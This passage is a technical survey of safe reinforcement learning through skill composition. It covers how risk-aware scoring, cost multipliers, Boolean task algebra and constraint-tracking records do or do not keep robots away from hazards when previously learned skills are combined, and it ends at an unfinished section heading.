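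*The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) argues that flaws in a combined skill matter less when the learner can choose a new combination afterwards. For example, a robot that drifts off course can steer back. This is reasonable for navigation errors, but not for harm that later actions can't undo, such as a spill.

Switching back to a careful skill may also come too late. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that are safe now from states that will stay safe under a particular policy. A robot moving quickly at the top of a ramp may not have spilled anything yet, but the careful skill, which would have approached the ramp slowly, may be unable to stop from this speed without a spill. Similar failures occur when skills run in sequence.

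An agent's old predictions can be wrong if other agents act differently, even when the room stays the same. Suppose two robots share a narrow corridor and have learned two arrangements for using it, one in which the first robot waits for the second and one in which the second waits for the first. Each robot has learned that going first works well. If each chooses an arrangement separately, both may enter at once.

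Zhao and Li proved that when agents choose separately, their team can get a lower return than it would from any policy in its library, even if each agent's reward depends only on its own actions. The stored values are based on teammates behaving as they did in training. Having the whole team follow one jointly trained policy at a time restores the guarantee, but then the agents can't pursue different goals. The guarantee covers only return and doesn't limit collisions.

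### When caution does carry over

GPI can preserve caution if the score includes the hazard. Let R be a skill's expected reward, C its expected number of hazards (both discounted) and λ the price of a hazard. With exact scores, the combined skill π satisfies $R_\pi - \lambda C_\pi \ge R_i - \lambda C_i$ for every source skill i. Rearranging gives a limit on its hazards:

$$C_\pi \le C_i + \frac{R_\pi - R_i}{\lambda}$$

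The combined skill can therefore cause more hazards than a source skill only if it earns enough extra reward to offset the penalty for them. If it can earn at most 10 more than the source skill, a penalty of 100 per hazard allows at most 0.1 extra hazards, whereas a penalty of 3 allows up to 3.3. This bound guarantees that the combined skill stays within a safety limit only if at least one source skill is below the limit by at least the number of extra hazards allowed.

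This protection depends on four conditions:

- The source skills and the new task must share the hazard term. If one skill's features count spills and another's don't, the agent can't compare their spills.
- The hazard must have the right weight for the new task. Larger rewards call for a higher price.
- The hazard estimates must be accurate wherever the combined skill might go. If they can be wrong by η, the formula needs an extra term of 2η/(1 − γ). With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, this is 0.4 hazards. Raising the price doesn't shrink this term, because it magnifies the errors in the hazard estimates as well.
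- No available reward can be large enough to buy the hazard.

According to Lin and Brown, the last condition holds for runs of L steps if the penalty is greater than 2L times the largest possible reward or loss in one step. The factor of 2 covers the extreme case in which the safe run loses the maximum at every step while the unsafe run gains it. With 100 steps and rewards between −1 and 1, any penalty above 200 makes every safe run better than every unsafe one.

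However, that result compares completed runs, and an agent usually has to choose between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. With a penalty of 201, an extra 0.5% chance of a violation lowers the expected score by only about 1, so the agent would accept that risk for an extra reward of 2. A high penalty reduces how often the agent takes such risks but doesn't rule them out.

Accurate estimates can also go out of date. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) studied a simulated maze in which the costly areas could change. Its method predicts where the agent will go separately from estimating the cost of each step. After a change, the method can update the cost estimate without retraining the whole network, and it adapted within a few interactions with the maze. It still has to observe the new costs, so the old skills alone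 don't supply caution about a new hazard.

### When a learner chooses the weights

In the option keyboard, the player sets the weight, so the right one is harder to guarantee. Suppose one cumulant adds 1 for each goal reached and another subtracts 1 for each hazard entered. A negative weight on the hazard cumulant rewards the agent for entering hazards.

Limiting the choice of weights may not help. If the player had the foraging experiment's eight weight vectors in the left/right example, three would reward hazards and two would ignore them. Even (1, 1), which values goals and avoids hazards, sets the hazard penalty at 1, below the threshold of 1.5, so the robot goes left. All three vectors that give goals a positive weight send it left.

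The player can still learn to be careful. If the task's reward subtracts 3 for each hazard, the player can discover that weights of (0, 1) send the robot right and earn more in this state. It may also correct mistakes in the source skills' predictions, because it learns from actual outcomes. Alegre and colleagues show that the best possible return is still achievable despite errors in the stored predictions, as long as in each state some choice of weights picks out the best action. But the player learns this caution anew and may have to enter hazards during training to do so.

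If the task's reward ignores hazards, a better player may be more dangerous, because it will be better at finding the weights that switch off caution when caution reduces reward. A designer could prevent this by fixing the hazard weight at 3 and capping the goal weight at 1, so that hitting a hazard always counts against the player at least as much as reaching three goals counts in its favor. This would suit hazards that are never worth seeking, but it would be too rigid for something like the nutrients in the foraging task, which were sometimes worth seeking.

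## Can caution be preserved by scoring old skills for risk and cost?

A combined skill can keep some of its source skills' caution if the scores it uses include danger as well as reward. Two methods build such scores from successor features. Risk-aware successor features subtract a penalty for variable returns. Safety-constrained transfer assigns a penalty to each hazard and adjusts it until the predicted exposure to hazards is within a safety limit.

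### Scoring for variable outcomes

Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, replaced the expected return with the entropic utility, a score that gives extra weight to bad outcomes:

$$U_\beta[G] = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[G] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[G]$$

When β is negative, the exponential is largest for the worst returns, so they count most. As β approaches 0, the score approaches the ordinary mean. The approximation on the right is good when β is close to 0.

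For the earlier shortcut over the wet floor, the approximation at β = −0.2 again gives about 6.5, while the exact utility is about 4.7. Both are below the dry route's 8, so the robot chooses that route under either score. But the variance term understates the exact utility's penalty for a rare, large loss.

The approximation is still attractive because an agent can compute it from stored predictions. Alongside the successor features ψ, the agent stores a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature's total varies and how the totals vary together. The score of a skill on a new task with weights w is then

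$$\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w + \frac{\beta}{2}\, w^{\top}\Sigma^\pi(s,a)\, w$$

Suppose slips and spills each happen on 10% of trips, and each one lowers the return by 5. The variance of the return is 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5 if they happen independently, and 9 if they always happen on the same trips. The off-diagonal entries of Σ account for this difference.

An agent can learn Σ with a recursion like the one for ψ:

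$$\Sigma^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\delta^{\top} + \gamma^2\, \Sigma^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\big]$$

Here δ is the gap between the stored prediction and the one the agent would make after seeing the next step. The recursion uses the estimate of ψ to estimate Σ, so errors in ψ spread to Σ. Gimelfarb and colleagues found this unworkable with deep neural networks and instead learned a 51-bar histogram for each feature's total. To keep this manageable, they treated the features as independent. In the example above, this assumption would give a variance of 4.5 even if every slip caused a spill.

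### How cautious skills lose their caution in the scoring

Training the source skills to avoid risk isn't enough to preserve caution. Gimelfarb and colleagues showed this on a 5 × 5 grid where the agent moves as intended 80% of the time and randomly otherwise. Reaching the goal adds 20 to the reward, and each step subtracts 1. Entering either of two types of trap ends the episode.

In one source task, both types of trap carry a penalty of 20, and the best risk-averse skill takes a safe route. In the other, neither type carries a penalty, and the best skill takes a hazardous route. Both skills were optimal for β = −0.1. In the target task, the first type carries a penalty of 20 and the second carries none.

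When the researchers scored these skills by expected return, generalised policy improvement (GPI) failed to find the best risk-averse route for the target task. When they changed only the scoring, using β = −0.1, GPI found that route by joining parts of the two source skills.

The wet-floor example shows why. A risk-averse skill takes the dry route, even though its stored mean is 8.5 for the shortcut and 8 for the dry route. A combined skill that compares these means takes the shortcut.

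With risk-averse scores, the GPI guarantee carries over. If an episode has n steps left and every score is within ε of the true utility, then

$$U_\beta^\pi(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_i U_\beta^{\pi_i}(s,a) - 2n\varepsilon$$

The proof has the same structure as the ordinary one. It works because the entropic utility never falls when every outcome improves, and because adding a fixed amount to every outcome raises the utility by exactly that amount.

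The theorem holds for any source skills, including ones that learned no caution. But ε has to include the error from using variance in place of the exact utility. That error was about 1.8 for the wet floor, and with 20 steps left, an error that size would allow a loss of 72. Like the ordinary guarantee, the theorem covers only the total score.

### When variance is the wrong measure of danger

Variance increases with good surprises as well as bad ones. Suppose a box is empty 19 times in 20 and otherwise holds a reward of 20. Opening it can't hurt. The reward has a mean of 1 and a variance of 19, so at β = −0.2 the approximation gives 1 − 1.9 = −0.9, and the robot leaves the box alone. The exact entropic utility is about 0.25, so a robot using that would open the box.

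Feng and colleagues observed this behaviour in a four-room environment where some objects gave a positive reward 5% of the time. The agent with risk-aware successor features didn't collect these objects, but the agent with safety-constrained transfer did.

Variance also doesn't capture dangers that are certain to occur. If a route always crosses a hazard at the same cost, its variance is zero. The cost lowers the mean but adds nothing to the risk penalty.

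Gimelfarb and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't easily use other measures of risk, such as the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation*, proposed learning the whole distribution of a policy's possible futures separately from the reward. An agent can then evaluate the risk of an old policy on a new task without further training. This method doesn't combine policies, so it would supply the scores for a risk-aware version of GPI but no guarantee about the resulting policy.

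### Tests of risk-aware scoring

Gimelfarb and colleagues first tested their method on 128 tasks in a 13 × 13 grid divided into four rooms, over 30 runs. The agent collected objects of three classes, whose rewards changed with every task. Some cells held traps that had a 5% chance of going off at each step, which brought a penalty of 2 and ended the episode.

At β = −2, the agent failed less and less often as it worked through the tasks, while an agent with ordinary successor features failed slightly more often over time. The cautious agent also collected less reward because it gave up objects close to traps. Changing β from 0 to −4 lowered its total reward by about 25%, compared with about 75% for another risk-averse method of reusing policies, which also generally failed more often. The study plots failures as curves and doesn't list totals.

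The agent had 20,000 steps of further learning on each task, so this experiment doesn't test reuse alone. The second experiment is stricter. In each of 10 runs, a simulated two-jointed robot arm trained on four targets and then had to reach eight others. Two of the training targets and four of the test targets lay inside hazardous circles. At each step inside a circle, the arm had a 3.5% chance of a failure, which carried a penalty of 3.

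The expected penalty for a step inside was therefore 0.105. Staying at the edge of the circle earned 0.24 less reward per step than staying at the centre, so an arm that maximized its average reward would go in, and any caution had to come from the aversion to risk.

The risk-averse arm had considerably fewer failures on the test targets than the risk-neutral one. It usually hovered at the edge of the hazardous circle, as close to the target as it could get without entering. This is good evidence that caution can carry over to targets the arm never trained on. However, the arm may have come across some of those hazards during training, and its features included a signal for failure.

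However, failure counts can mislead without success rates. A risk-averse agent without successor features, which took the target's position as an input, failed slightly less often at most settings of β. But it couldn't reliably reach some targets, and an arm that never gets near a target also avoids the hazard around it.

### Scoring against a safety limit

Safety-constrained transfer keeps cost separate from reward. Feng and colleagues stated the limit as a minimum amount of safety, but it is equivalent to a cap d on expected cost. For a policy with expected reward R and expected cost C, the method uses the Lagrangian, a standard way to turn a limit into a price:

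$$L(\pi,\lambda) = R_\pi - \lambda\,(C_\pi - d)$$

The multiplier λ is the price of going over the limit. The agent predicts reward and cost from the same successor features, with weights $w_r$ and $w_c$, and GPI picks the action

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w_r - \lambda\, \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w_c$$

The term λd is the same for every action, so it drops out of the choice.

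The method estimates λ from the source skills alone. It starts at λ = 0, finds the source skill with the highest value of L, and then adjusts λ according to that skill's cost:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C_i - d)\big)$$

The step size η shrinks over time. The paper's printed update uses the skill's reward where its constraint value should be. This must be a mistake, because the derivative of L with respect to λ is d − C, which has no reward term, so lowering L means moving λ by C − d. If the update used reward, a high-reward skill could lower the penalty on hazards no matter how many it caused. Girstl and colleagues use cost minus budget in their version of the rule.

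In the coffee example, λ settles at 8, the value at which the edge route becomes the better choice. If the coffee's reward doubles, λ settles at 16 without the robot making any new trips.

The procedure works only if some mixture of the source skills meets the limit on the new task. A mixture means choosing one skill at random and following it throughout. With a single limit, at least one source skill must meet it alone, because the mixture's expected cost is an average of the skills' expected costs. If every skill exceeds the limit, λ keeps rising forever. With several limits, a mixture can meet them all even when no single skill does. For example, an equal mixture of two skills with costs (0, 2) and (2, 0) has expected costs of (1, 1), which meets a limit of 1 on each cost.

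### What the error bound covers

Feng and colleagues proved a bound on the gap between the Lagrangian score of the best policy that meets the limit and that of the combined skill. Let λ* be the ideal multiplier for the new task, $\hat\lambda$ the estimate, and $\lambda_i^*$ the ideal multiplier for source task i. In terms of cost, with each step's cost between 0 and 1, the gap is at most the smallest value over i of

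$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\lVert w_r - w_{r,i}\rVert + \phi_{\max}\lVert \lambda^* w_c - \lambda_i^* w_{c,i}\rVert + |\lambda^*-\hat\lambda| + \varepsilon(1+\hat\lambda)\Big) + 2d\,|\lambda^*-\lambda_i^*|$$

With γ = 0.95, the factor in front is 40. Each term has a separate meaning:

- The difference in reward weights measures how far the new task's goals are from those of the source task.
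- The difference in cost weights, each multiplied by its ideal λ, measures how far apart the safety requirements are. Suppose the hazards are the same but the ideal multiplier is 16 where it used to be 8. If the features and cost weights have length 1, this term alone adds 320.
- The error in the estimated multiplier adds 40 for each unit.
- Prediction errors count once for reward and $\hat\lambda$ times for cost. An ε of 0.01 with a multiplier of 16 adds 6.8.
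- The last term adds 1.6 if the cap is 0.1 and the ideal multipliers differ by 8.

These figures are too large to certify a particular robot. The bound is more useful for showing that a poor estimate of λ can do as much harm as a poor choice of source skills.

Even a gap of zero wouldn't establish that the combined skill meets the limit, because the score allows reward to pay for extra cost.

### The two rooms again

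In the two-room example, each room has a shortcut that is worth 5 and causes one bump, and the limit is one bump. The table gives the Lagrangian score, which is reward minus λ times the number of bumps over the limit.

| Shortcuts taken | Reward | Bumps | λ = 4 | λ = 5 | λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| One | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

As before, the choice switches from both shortcuts to neither at a multiplier of 5, which is also the ideal multiplier. All three choices tie there, so the robot could break the limit and still have the best possible score.

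Estimating λ from the source skills doesn't help here. Each source skill causes exactly one bump, so $C_i - d$ is zero and λ stays at its starting value of 0. The combined skill then takes both shortcuts. The estimate is correct for mixtures of whole source skills, but GPI switches between skills along the way and produces a total cost that none of them had.

One remedy is for the robot to toss a coin before each trip to choose between λ = 4 and λ = 6, then use that value for the whole trip. It would average one bump and a reward of 5 per trip, but half of its trips would have two bumps.

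A better remedy is to subtract the bumps that have already happened from the cap. After the first bump, the robot should re-estimate λ with a cap of 0. The second skill's bump then exceeds the cap, so λ rises until skipping the second shortcut scores at least as well as taking it. Feng and colleagues do re-estimate λ during a run, but this fails if the cap stays at one bump, because the prediction in the second room counts only future bumps.

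A skill that takes its cost limit as an input would suit this kind of bookkeeping. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained a single policy at a few cost limits, then gave it new limits without further training. In the two rooms, a designer could lower the limit from one bump to none after the first shortcut. But this requires training a new policy for the purpose, so it doesn't solve the problem of combining old skills.

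Girstl and colleagues adjust λ after each episode according to the cost the agent incurred. In the two rooms, λ would rise after a trip with two bumps and fall after a trip with none, so the average number of bumps would stay near the limit. For this to work, the agent would have to exceed the limit on some trips.

### Tests of safety-constrained transfer

Feng and colleagues compared their method with ordinary successor features, risk-aware successor features and two methods that learned each task without transfer. They tested the methods on the four rooms with 128 tasks, the robot arm, and a simulated robot that drove to a goal past two traps. The driving robot could earn extra reward from two buttons, one of which was inside a trap. In two of the four driving tasks, the button in the trap gave more reward than the other.

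Safety-constrained transfer generally had the fewest failures in all three settings. But the comparison with risk-aware successor features was somewhat lopsided, because those features penalize variance and the main tests used a fixed cost for each step in a hazard, which adds little variance. In the four rooms, the cost was 0.1, the expected loss from the earlier 5% chance of losing 2. When Feng and colleagues made the hazards random again, the two methods were about equally safe.

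Many of the remaining failures came from exploration, since the agent sometimes acted at random to learn. In a version of the four-room test with no random actions after task 64, failures almost stopped.

Feng and colleagues also tested the estimated multiplier without GPI, copying only the previous task's successor features. Failures stayed at about the same level, but rewards were lower. In these tests, the multiplier's penalty on cost kept the agent safe, and combining skills through GPI increased its rewards.

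Estimating λ less often led to more failures, but still clearly fewer than fixing λ at 0 or 1. This doesn't show that every fixed λ would fail. With λ at 1, a step in a trap carries a penalty of 0.1, while an object could be worth up to 1, so fixing λ at 10 or 20 would have been a harder test.

### What the scores need to know in advance

Like plain successor features, both methods assume that the environment itself stays the same. If someone waxes the floor, the predicted number of slips will be wrong no matter how heavily each slip is penalized.

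Both also relied on features that already represented the danger. In Gimelfarb and colleagues' experiments, the four-room and robot-arm agents received a feature that signalled failure, and the robot arm also received the correct weights.

Finally, the agent has to compare every available action, so both studies reduced the robot arm's continuous motor commands to three levels per joint, or nine actions in all. Feng and colleagues leave a version for continuous actions with a similar guarantee as an open problem.

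Caution can make some predictions worse. Girstl and colleagues trained an agent to avoid a diamond-shaped area, then swapped the permitted and forbidden areas. The agent found a path through the area it used to avoid. But retraining the full system sometimes made the agent perform worse unless its feature network had first been trained on random positions from the whole map. Girstl and colleagues suspect the agent had no good features for places the old limit had kept it from visiting.

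### Adding caution only when the danger is known

Chehade, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *TRAM*, go further and argue that source skills should learn without any aversion to risk, because cautious training removes behaviours that a later task might need. Their method adds caution only when someone specifies the danger. It then takes each source skill's value for the new task and subtracts a penalty based on how often that skill visits the hazard.

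In a robot arm task with a barrier that appeared after training, this lowered the failure rate from 85% to 26% but modestly increased the final distance from the target. In a driving task with 1,000 episodes, the chance of hitting a new barrier fell from 0.502 to 0.209. Risk-aware successor features improved only modestly on the risk-neutral agent in the driving task, since the variance of the return gives little information about where a barrier is.

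These are large improvements for a method that needs no retraining, but a robot that hits a barrier in a fifth of its runs is not safe. The scoring rule may contribute to this because it gives each source skill a single penalty, which is the same in every state and for every action. If stepping into the barrier and then following a careful skill would earn the most reward, the rule applies only that skill's usual low penalty. Chehade and colleagues say that screening the source skills does not certify the combined one.

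The case for risk-neutral sources also depends on which skills are in the library. Chehade and colleagues proved that a risk-neutral library can do at least as well as a cautious one if mixtures of its skills cover everything that mixtures of the cautious skills can do. Risk-neutral training doesn't ensure this coverage. If every skill in the library goes through the same doorway, no penalty can produce a route around it. When the hazards are known beforehand and won't change, Lin and Brown's results favour building caution into the skills.

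A heavier penalty can make the robot safer but less likely to reach its goal. In a separate test with new goals, Chehade and colleagues compared their method, which combines old skills, with a policy trained on the new task for about 40 minutes under a 10% limit on barrier hits. The trained policy reached the goal in 99.7% of runs and hit the barrier in 24%. With a very large penalty, their method hit the barrier in 8.6% of runs but reached the goal in 10%.

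## Can "reach this" and "avoid that" be learned separately and joined by logic?

When a hazard only carries a penalty, a large enough reward can outweigh it. Joining skills with logic looks stricter. *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) gives exact rules for joining skills with "and", "or" and "not" without further training, but the rules only govern where the agent ends up. A robot that joins "reach a table" and "don't get wet" can follow them perfectly and still take a quick route through water to a dry table, even though the "and" should rule that out.

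### How the Boolean task algebra works

The method applies to a family of tasks in one environment, where every action has a predictable result. The tasks differ only in the reward for ending at each goal. A "goal" here is any place where a task can end, including places that a particular task treats as bad.

An ordinary action value isn't enough for this, because it reflects only the best goal for one task. If the nearest table is wet, a skill for reaching tables has a value for going to that table but none for going to the dry one further on. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore use an extended value function $Q(s,g,a)$, which gives the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then heading for goal $g$. During training, the agent receives a large penalty for ending anywhere other than $g$, so it learns how to reach every goal.

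The three logical operations are then simple arithmetic:

$$Q_{A \wedge B} = \min(Q_A, Q_B), \qquad Q_{A \vee B} = \max(Q_A, Q_B), \qquad Q_{\neg A} = (Q_{\text{best}} + Q_{\text{worst}}) - Q_A$$

Here $Q_{\text{best}}$ belongs to a task in which every goal earns the high reward, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ to one in which every goal earns the low reward. "Not" reflects a value between these two, which swaps good and bad endings.

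Suppose a robot can end its trip at a wet patch 2 steps away, a wet table 4 steps away or a dry table 6 steps away. Each step subtracts 0.1 from its reward. Ending at a wanted place adds 2, and ending at an unwanted one subtracts a further 0.1.

| Place | If wanted | If unwanted | Table | Wet | Not wet | Table and not wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet patch | 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
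| Wet table | 1.6 | −0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dry table | 1.4 | −0.7 | 1.4 | −0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

For the dry table, the "not wet" score is (1.4 − 0.7) − (−0.7) = 1.4. The last column is the smaller of the "table" and "not wet" scores, and it is correctly highest for the dry table. Unlike the option keyboard's weighted sums, this minimum gives a wet table no partial credit. The robot then picks the goal and action with the highest score, which is generalised policy improvement with one source policy for each goal.

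Nangue Tasse and colleagues proved that the combined policy is optimal for the combined task. K base tasks can be combined in up to $2^{2^K}$ ways, so two were enough for 16 tasks in their four-room grid. In a version with 40 goals, the agent needed seven base tasks, while a method that supported only "or" needed 40. They also trained an agent on images from a simple video game to collect blue objects and to collect squares. It could then immediately collect objects that were blue or square but not both.

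### Why "not wet" doesn't keep the robot dry

In the example, suppose the six-step route to the dry table crosses the wet patch and a route around it takes ten steps. The robot scores 1.4 for crossing and 1.0 for the detour, so it crosses. It still satisfies "table and not wet", because it ends at a dry table.

The large penalty from training doesn't stop the agent from passing through an unwanted goal. In the four-room experiments, a goal ended the episode only if the agent chose to stay there, so passing through an unwanted one brought no larger penalty than any other step.

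In *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) formalised the result that two extended value functions are enough for every combination of tasks when actions have predictable results and endings have only two possible rewards. One is for when every goal is wanted, and the other is for when none is. In the table above, for example, every score in the last four columns comes from the "if wanted" or "if unwanted" column. A "not wet" skill therefore contains little, because an agent can combine tasks by working out the set of wanted goals and copying the matching values.

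This makes the method more efficient, but training a separate "not wet" skill adds nothing. Because the best route to each goal is the same in every task, the skill learns which endings to reject but not how to stay dry on the way.

### Penalties along the way

Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, changed the training so that the route matters too. Their work appeared at a conference the following year as *Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics* (2024). They call a path pure if the only labelled region it enters is the goal. When no pure path exists, they offer two definitions of the next best thing:

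- A minimum-violation path enters as few unwanted regions as possible and treats them all as equally bad.
- A prioritised-safety path avoids the specifically forbidden regions altogether, then enters as few of the others as possible.

Both definitions count entries into a region, so a long walk across a wet floor counts the same as a single step on it.

The training rewards form a ladder, in which each rung is a multiple $C_p$ of the one below. With a step cost of 0.1 and $C_p = 20$, the penalties are:

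| Event | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0.1 |
| Passing through an unwanted region | 2 |
| Passing through a forbidden region | 40 |
| Ending at the intended goal when the task doesn't want it | 40 |
| Ending somewhere other than the intended goal | 800 |

The multiplier is roughly the number of extra steps the robot will take to avoid one bad region. For the proofs to hold, it must be at least as large as the number of steps in the longest path an optimal policy would take. The total penalty for a whole path of ordinary steps is then no larger than the penalty for one bad step, and the total for a whole path of bad steps is no larger than the penalty for one forbidden step. In the example, crossing the wet patch now scores 2 − 0.5 − 2 = −0.5, while the detour still scores 1.0, so the robot takes the detour.

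The two definitions lead to different choices when every route crosses something the robot should avoid. Suppose the robot can reach the table either over a wet patch or over a rug and then a play mat. Under minimum violation, the penalty is 2 for the wet patch and 4 for the other route, so the robot crosses the wet patch. Under prioritised safety, with the wet patch forbidden, the penalties are 40 and 4, so it crosses the rug and the mat.

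Neither definition guarantees that the robot will stay out of a forbidden region. Suppose the only way to the table is over the wet patch. Before counting ordinary steps, crossing scores 2 − 40 = −38, while giving up and ending on the rug scores −40. The robot therefore crosses if the table isn't much further away than the rug. Leahy and colleagues say that their policies put reaching the goal first and break safety conditions as little as possible when they have to. A designer who would rather have the robot refuse the task needs a stronger guarantee.

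### When two separately learned avoidances disagree

Minimum violation works with all three logical operations. Leahy and colleagues proved that combining skills trained this way gives the same behaviour as training on the combined task, if actions have predictable results and the stored values are optimal.

Prioritised safety is harder to combine. Reflecting the "wet" skill doesn't produce a skill that gives wet floors the extra penalty, so the robot has to learn a "not wet" skill directly. Even then, two such skills may not combine properly, because each stores the best path to each goal under its own prohibition, and the best path under both prohibitions may differ from either. The stored value of an action off a skill's preferred path is usually calculated as if the robot will then return to that path. The combined robot can therefore step back and forth forever, which Leahy and colleagues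 call chattering.

Two proposed changes would restore the guarantee. One is to use only one "not" skill at a time, so a robot that must avoid both A and B needs a single skill trained in advance to avoid both. The other is to store extra paths for a known number of situations in which the robot may have to cross certain regions. In the worst case, this doubles the number of stored values for each region, so ten regions require 1,024 times as many. Even then, the robot may loop if every path crosses a forbidden region.

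"Reach C" and "avoid A" can be learned separately and joined with a guarantee, but "avoid A" and "avoid B" generally can't, which is a significant limit on learning caution in separate pieces.

Continuous actions add another restriction, because the robot can't compare them all. For "and", the method compares each skill's value for its own preferred action and follows the skill with the lower value. This is valid for minimum violation, but prioritised safety may require an action that neither skill prefers.

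Leahy and colleagues tested the method in a small grid, an item-collection game with image input, and a 3D physics simulation with 96 readings like those from a distance sensor. In the game, they allowed 2 million training steps to learn to reach items and another 2 million to learn the penalties, though both stages converged in about half that. They then trained the agent on closely spaced items for a final 20,000 to 60,000 steps. The 3D agent trained for up to 4 million steps in random layouts and another million in the layout used for the demonstration. Penalties made training harder, and in the game it helped to introduce them only after the agent could reach its goals.

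The resulting trajectories show the intended behaviour, such as reaching a blue sphere while avoiding the other objects. Prioritised safety often worked in the grid without looping, even when the researchers ignored the extra conditions. But they chose the best policies from four random seeds and showed example paths, so the experiments don't show how often violations occur.

### Keeping a record of broken rules

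Another way to make the route matter is to give the agent a memory of the constraints it has broken. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) adds this record to the agent's state. If a robot starts on a dry floor and steps on a wet one, the record changes and stays changed until the current stage of the task ends.

Arriving at the dry table with a clean record is now a different goal from arriving there with a broken one. The plain algebra can therefore express avoidance by requiring that the robot end at a table and not have a broken record. In the example, arriving with a clean record by the ten-step detour scores 1.0 and arriving with a broken one scores −0.7, so the robot takes the detour.

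The method also handles sequences of goals, which designers write in linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One task is to go to a button and then to a cylinder without ever entering a blue region. Ordinary skills for reaching buttons and cylinders would fail because they go through any blue region in their path.

The agent turns the instruction into action in three steps:

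1. Software translates the instruction into a reward machine, a diagram of the task's stages and the events that lead from one to the next.
2. The agent plans over this diagram to find which event makes progress at each stage and which events make success impossible.
3. At each stage, it combines its stored skills to cause the useful event without causing a ruinous one. Here it first seeks a button outside the blue regions, with no blue region on its record, and then a cylinder on the same terms.

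Nangue Tasse and colleagues proved that the agent completes the task and obeys its constraints if actions have predictable results, the skills are optimal, and the agent can achieve every event in the diagram from every state. The last condition is hard to meet, and the theorem doesn't apply if, for example, blue regions surround the robot so that it can't reach a button without entering one.

They tested what happens without this condition by turning one of two coffee machines in a simulated office into a trap that the agent couldn't leave. The agent went to the nearest machine, so it failed a delivery task when it started closer to the trap. On another task it failed from every starting point, because its plan required it to be in two places at once. Further training on each task produced an optimal policy. *Comp-LTL* (2024) addresses part of this problem for Leahy and colleagues' skills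 by planning over an abstract map whose links show which combinations of skills are feasible.

### Tests of the record-keeping method

The office also provides the best evidence that this kind of caution carries over when skills are recombined. In all four of its main tasks, such as delivering coffee and mail or patrolling four rooms, the agent must not break any decorations. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained the basic skills for 100,000 steps, then combined them for all four tasks and got near-optimal returns over 60 runs. When Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof repeated these tasks with three training runs, the success rate reached 100% by the end of training. Breaking a decoration counts as failure, so the combined skills did avoid the decorations. However, the office is a small grid with 120 positions and fully predictable moves.

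Results were more mixed in a game where the agent saw only images. One task was to keep picking up objects that were blue or square, but never blue squares. Average returns over 100 runs were close to optimal, but Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that small errors in the skills sometimes built up and caused failures on this task and another.

The third setting was Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for research on safe learning. The agent had 60 sensor readings and chose a direction and force at each step. It learned four basic skills, one each for buttons, cylinders and blue regions, and one for the record of blue regions entered. It then attempted six tasks. One was to go to a button, then to a cylinder without entering a blue region, then to a button inside a blue region, and finally back to a cylinder. The agent must avoid blue regions in one stage of this task and enter one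 in another, so always avoiding them would fail.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues showed trajectories that complete these tasks but gave no success rates. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof later tested the method with two training runs and 500 episodes per task. They found that success improved with training and that learning extra base skills didn't help. They averaged success over tasks with and without a rule against blue regions, so the result doesn't measure avoidance separately.

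### When actions have uncertain results

All of these guarantees assume that actions have predictable results. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof constructed an example of what can go wrong without this assumption. In a version with two tables, a robot can go directly to either table for a penalty of 0.5, or ride a conveyor that drops it at either table with equal chance for a penalty of 0.125. Ending at a wanted table earns a reward of 1.

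| Choice | Only table 1 wanted | Only table 2 wanted | Either table wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to table 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to table 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ride the conveyor | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.875 |

The conveyor is best if either table will do, but it isn't the best choice for reaching a particular table. An agent that stored only the best policy for each table would never ride the conveyor. In the general version, every non-empty set of wanted goals has a different best action. There are $2^n - 1$ such sets for n goals, or 1,023 for ten goals, so no small collection of stored policies can produce the best behaviour for all of them.

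A similar problem can affect avoidance. On an icy ledge with a drop on each side, a skill that avoids only the left drop keeps to the right edge, and a skill that avoids only the right drop keeps to the left. The safest path is down the middle, which neither skill would take.

The counterexample describes a worst case, and combining skills this way may work much better in ordinary environments. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also tested grids in which each move slipped in the wrong direction with a probability between 0 and 0.5. Both the original algebra and their two-function version stayed close to the best possible return when slips were rare but fell below it when slips were common.

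The original algebra did worse, especially on tasks with many "nots". With 16 goals and a slip probability of 0.5, its average return was 0.51 below the two-function version's when 20–40% of the terms were negated, and 1.34 below when 60–80% were. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof attribute this to the way "not" combines errors. "And" and "or" pass on one of their inputs unchanged, but "not" adds and subtracts three estimates, so if each is wrong by up to 0.1, the result can be wrong by 0.3. This matters for caution because designers write prohibitions with "not". The difference disappeared in an image-based game, but only one of the five tasks there contained a negation.

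### A method said never to break safety rules

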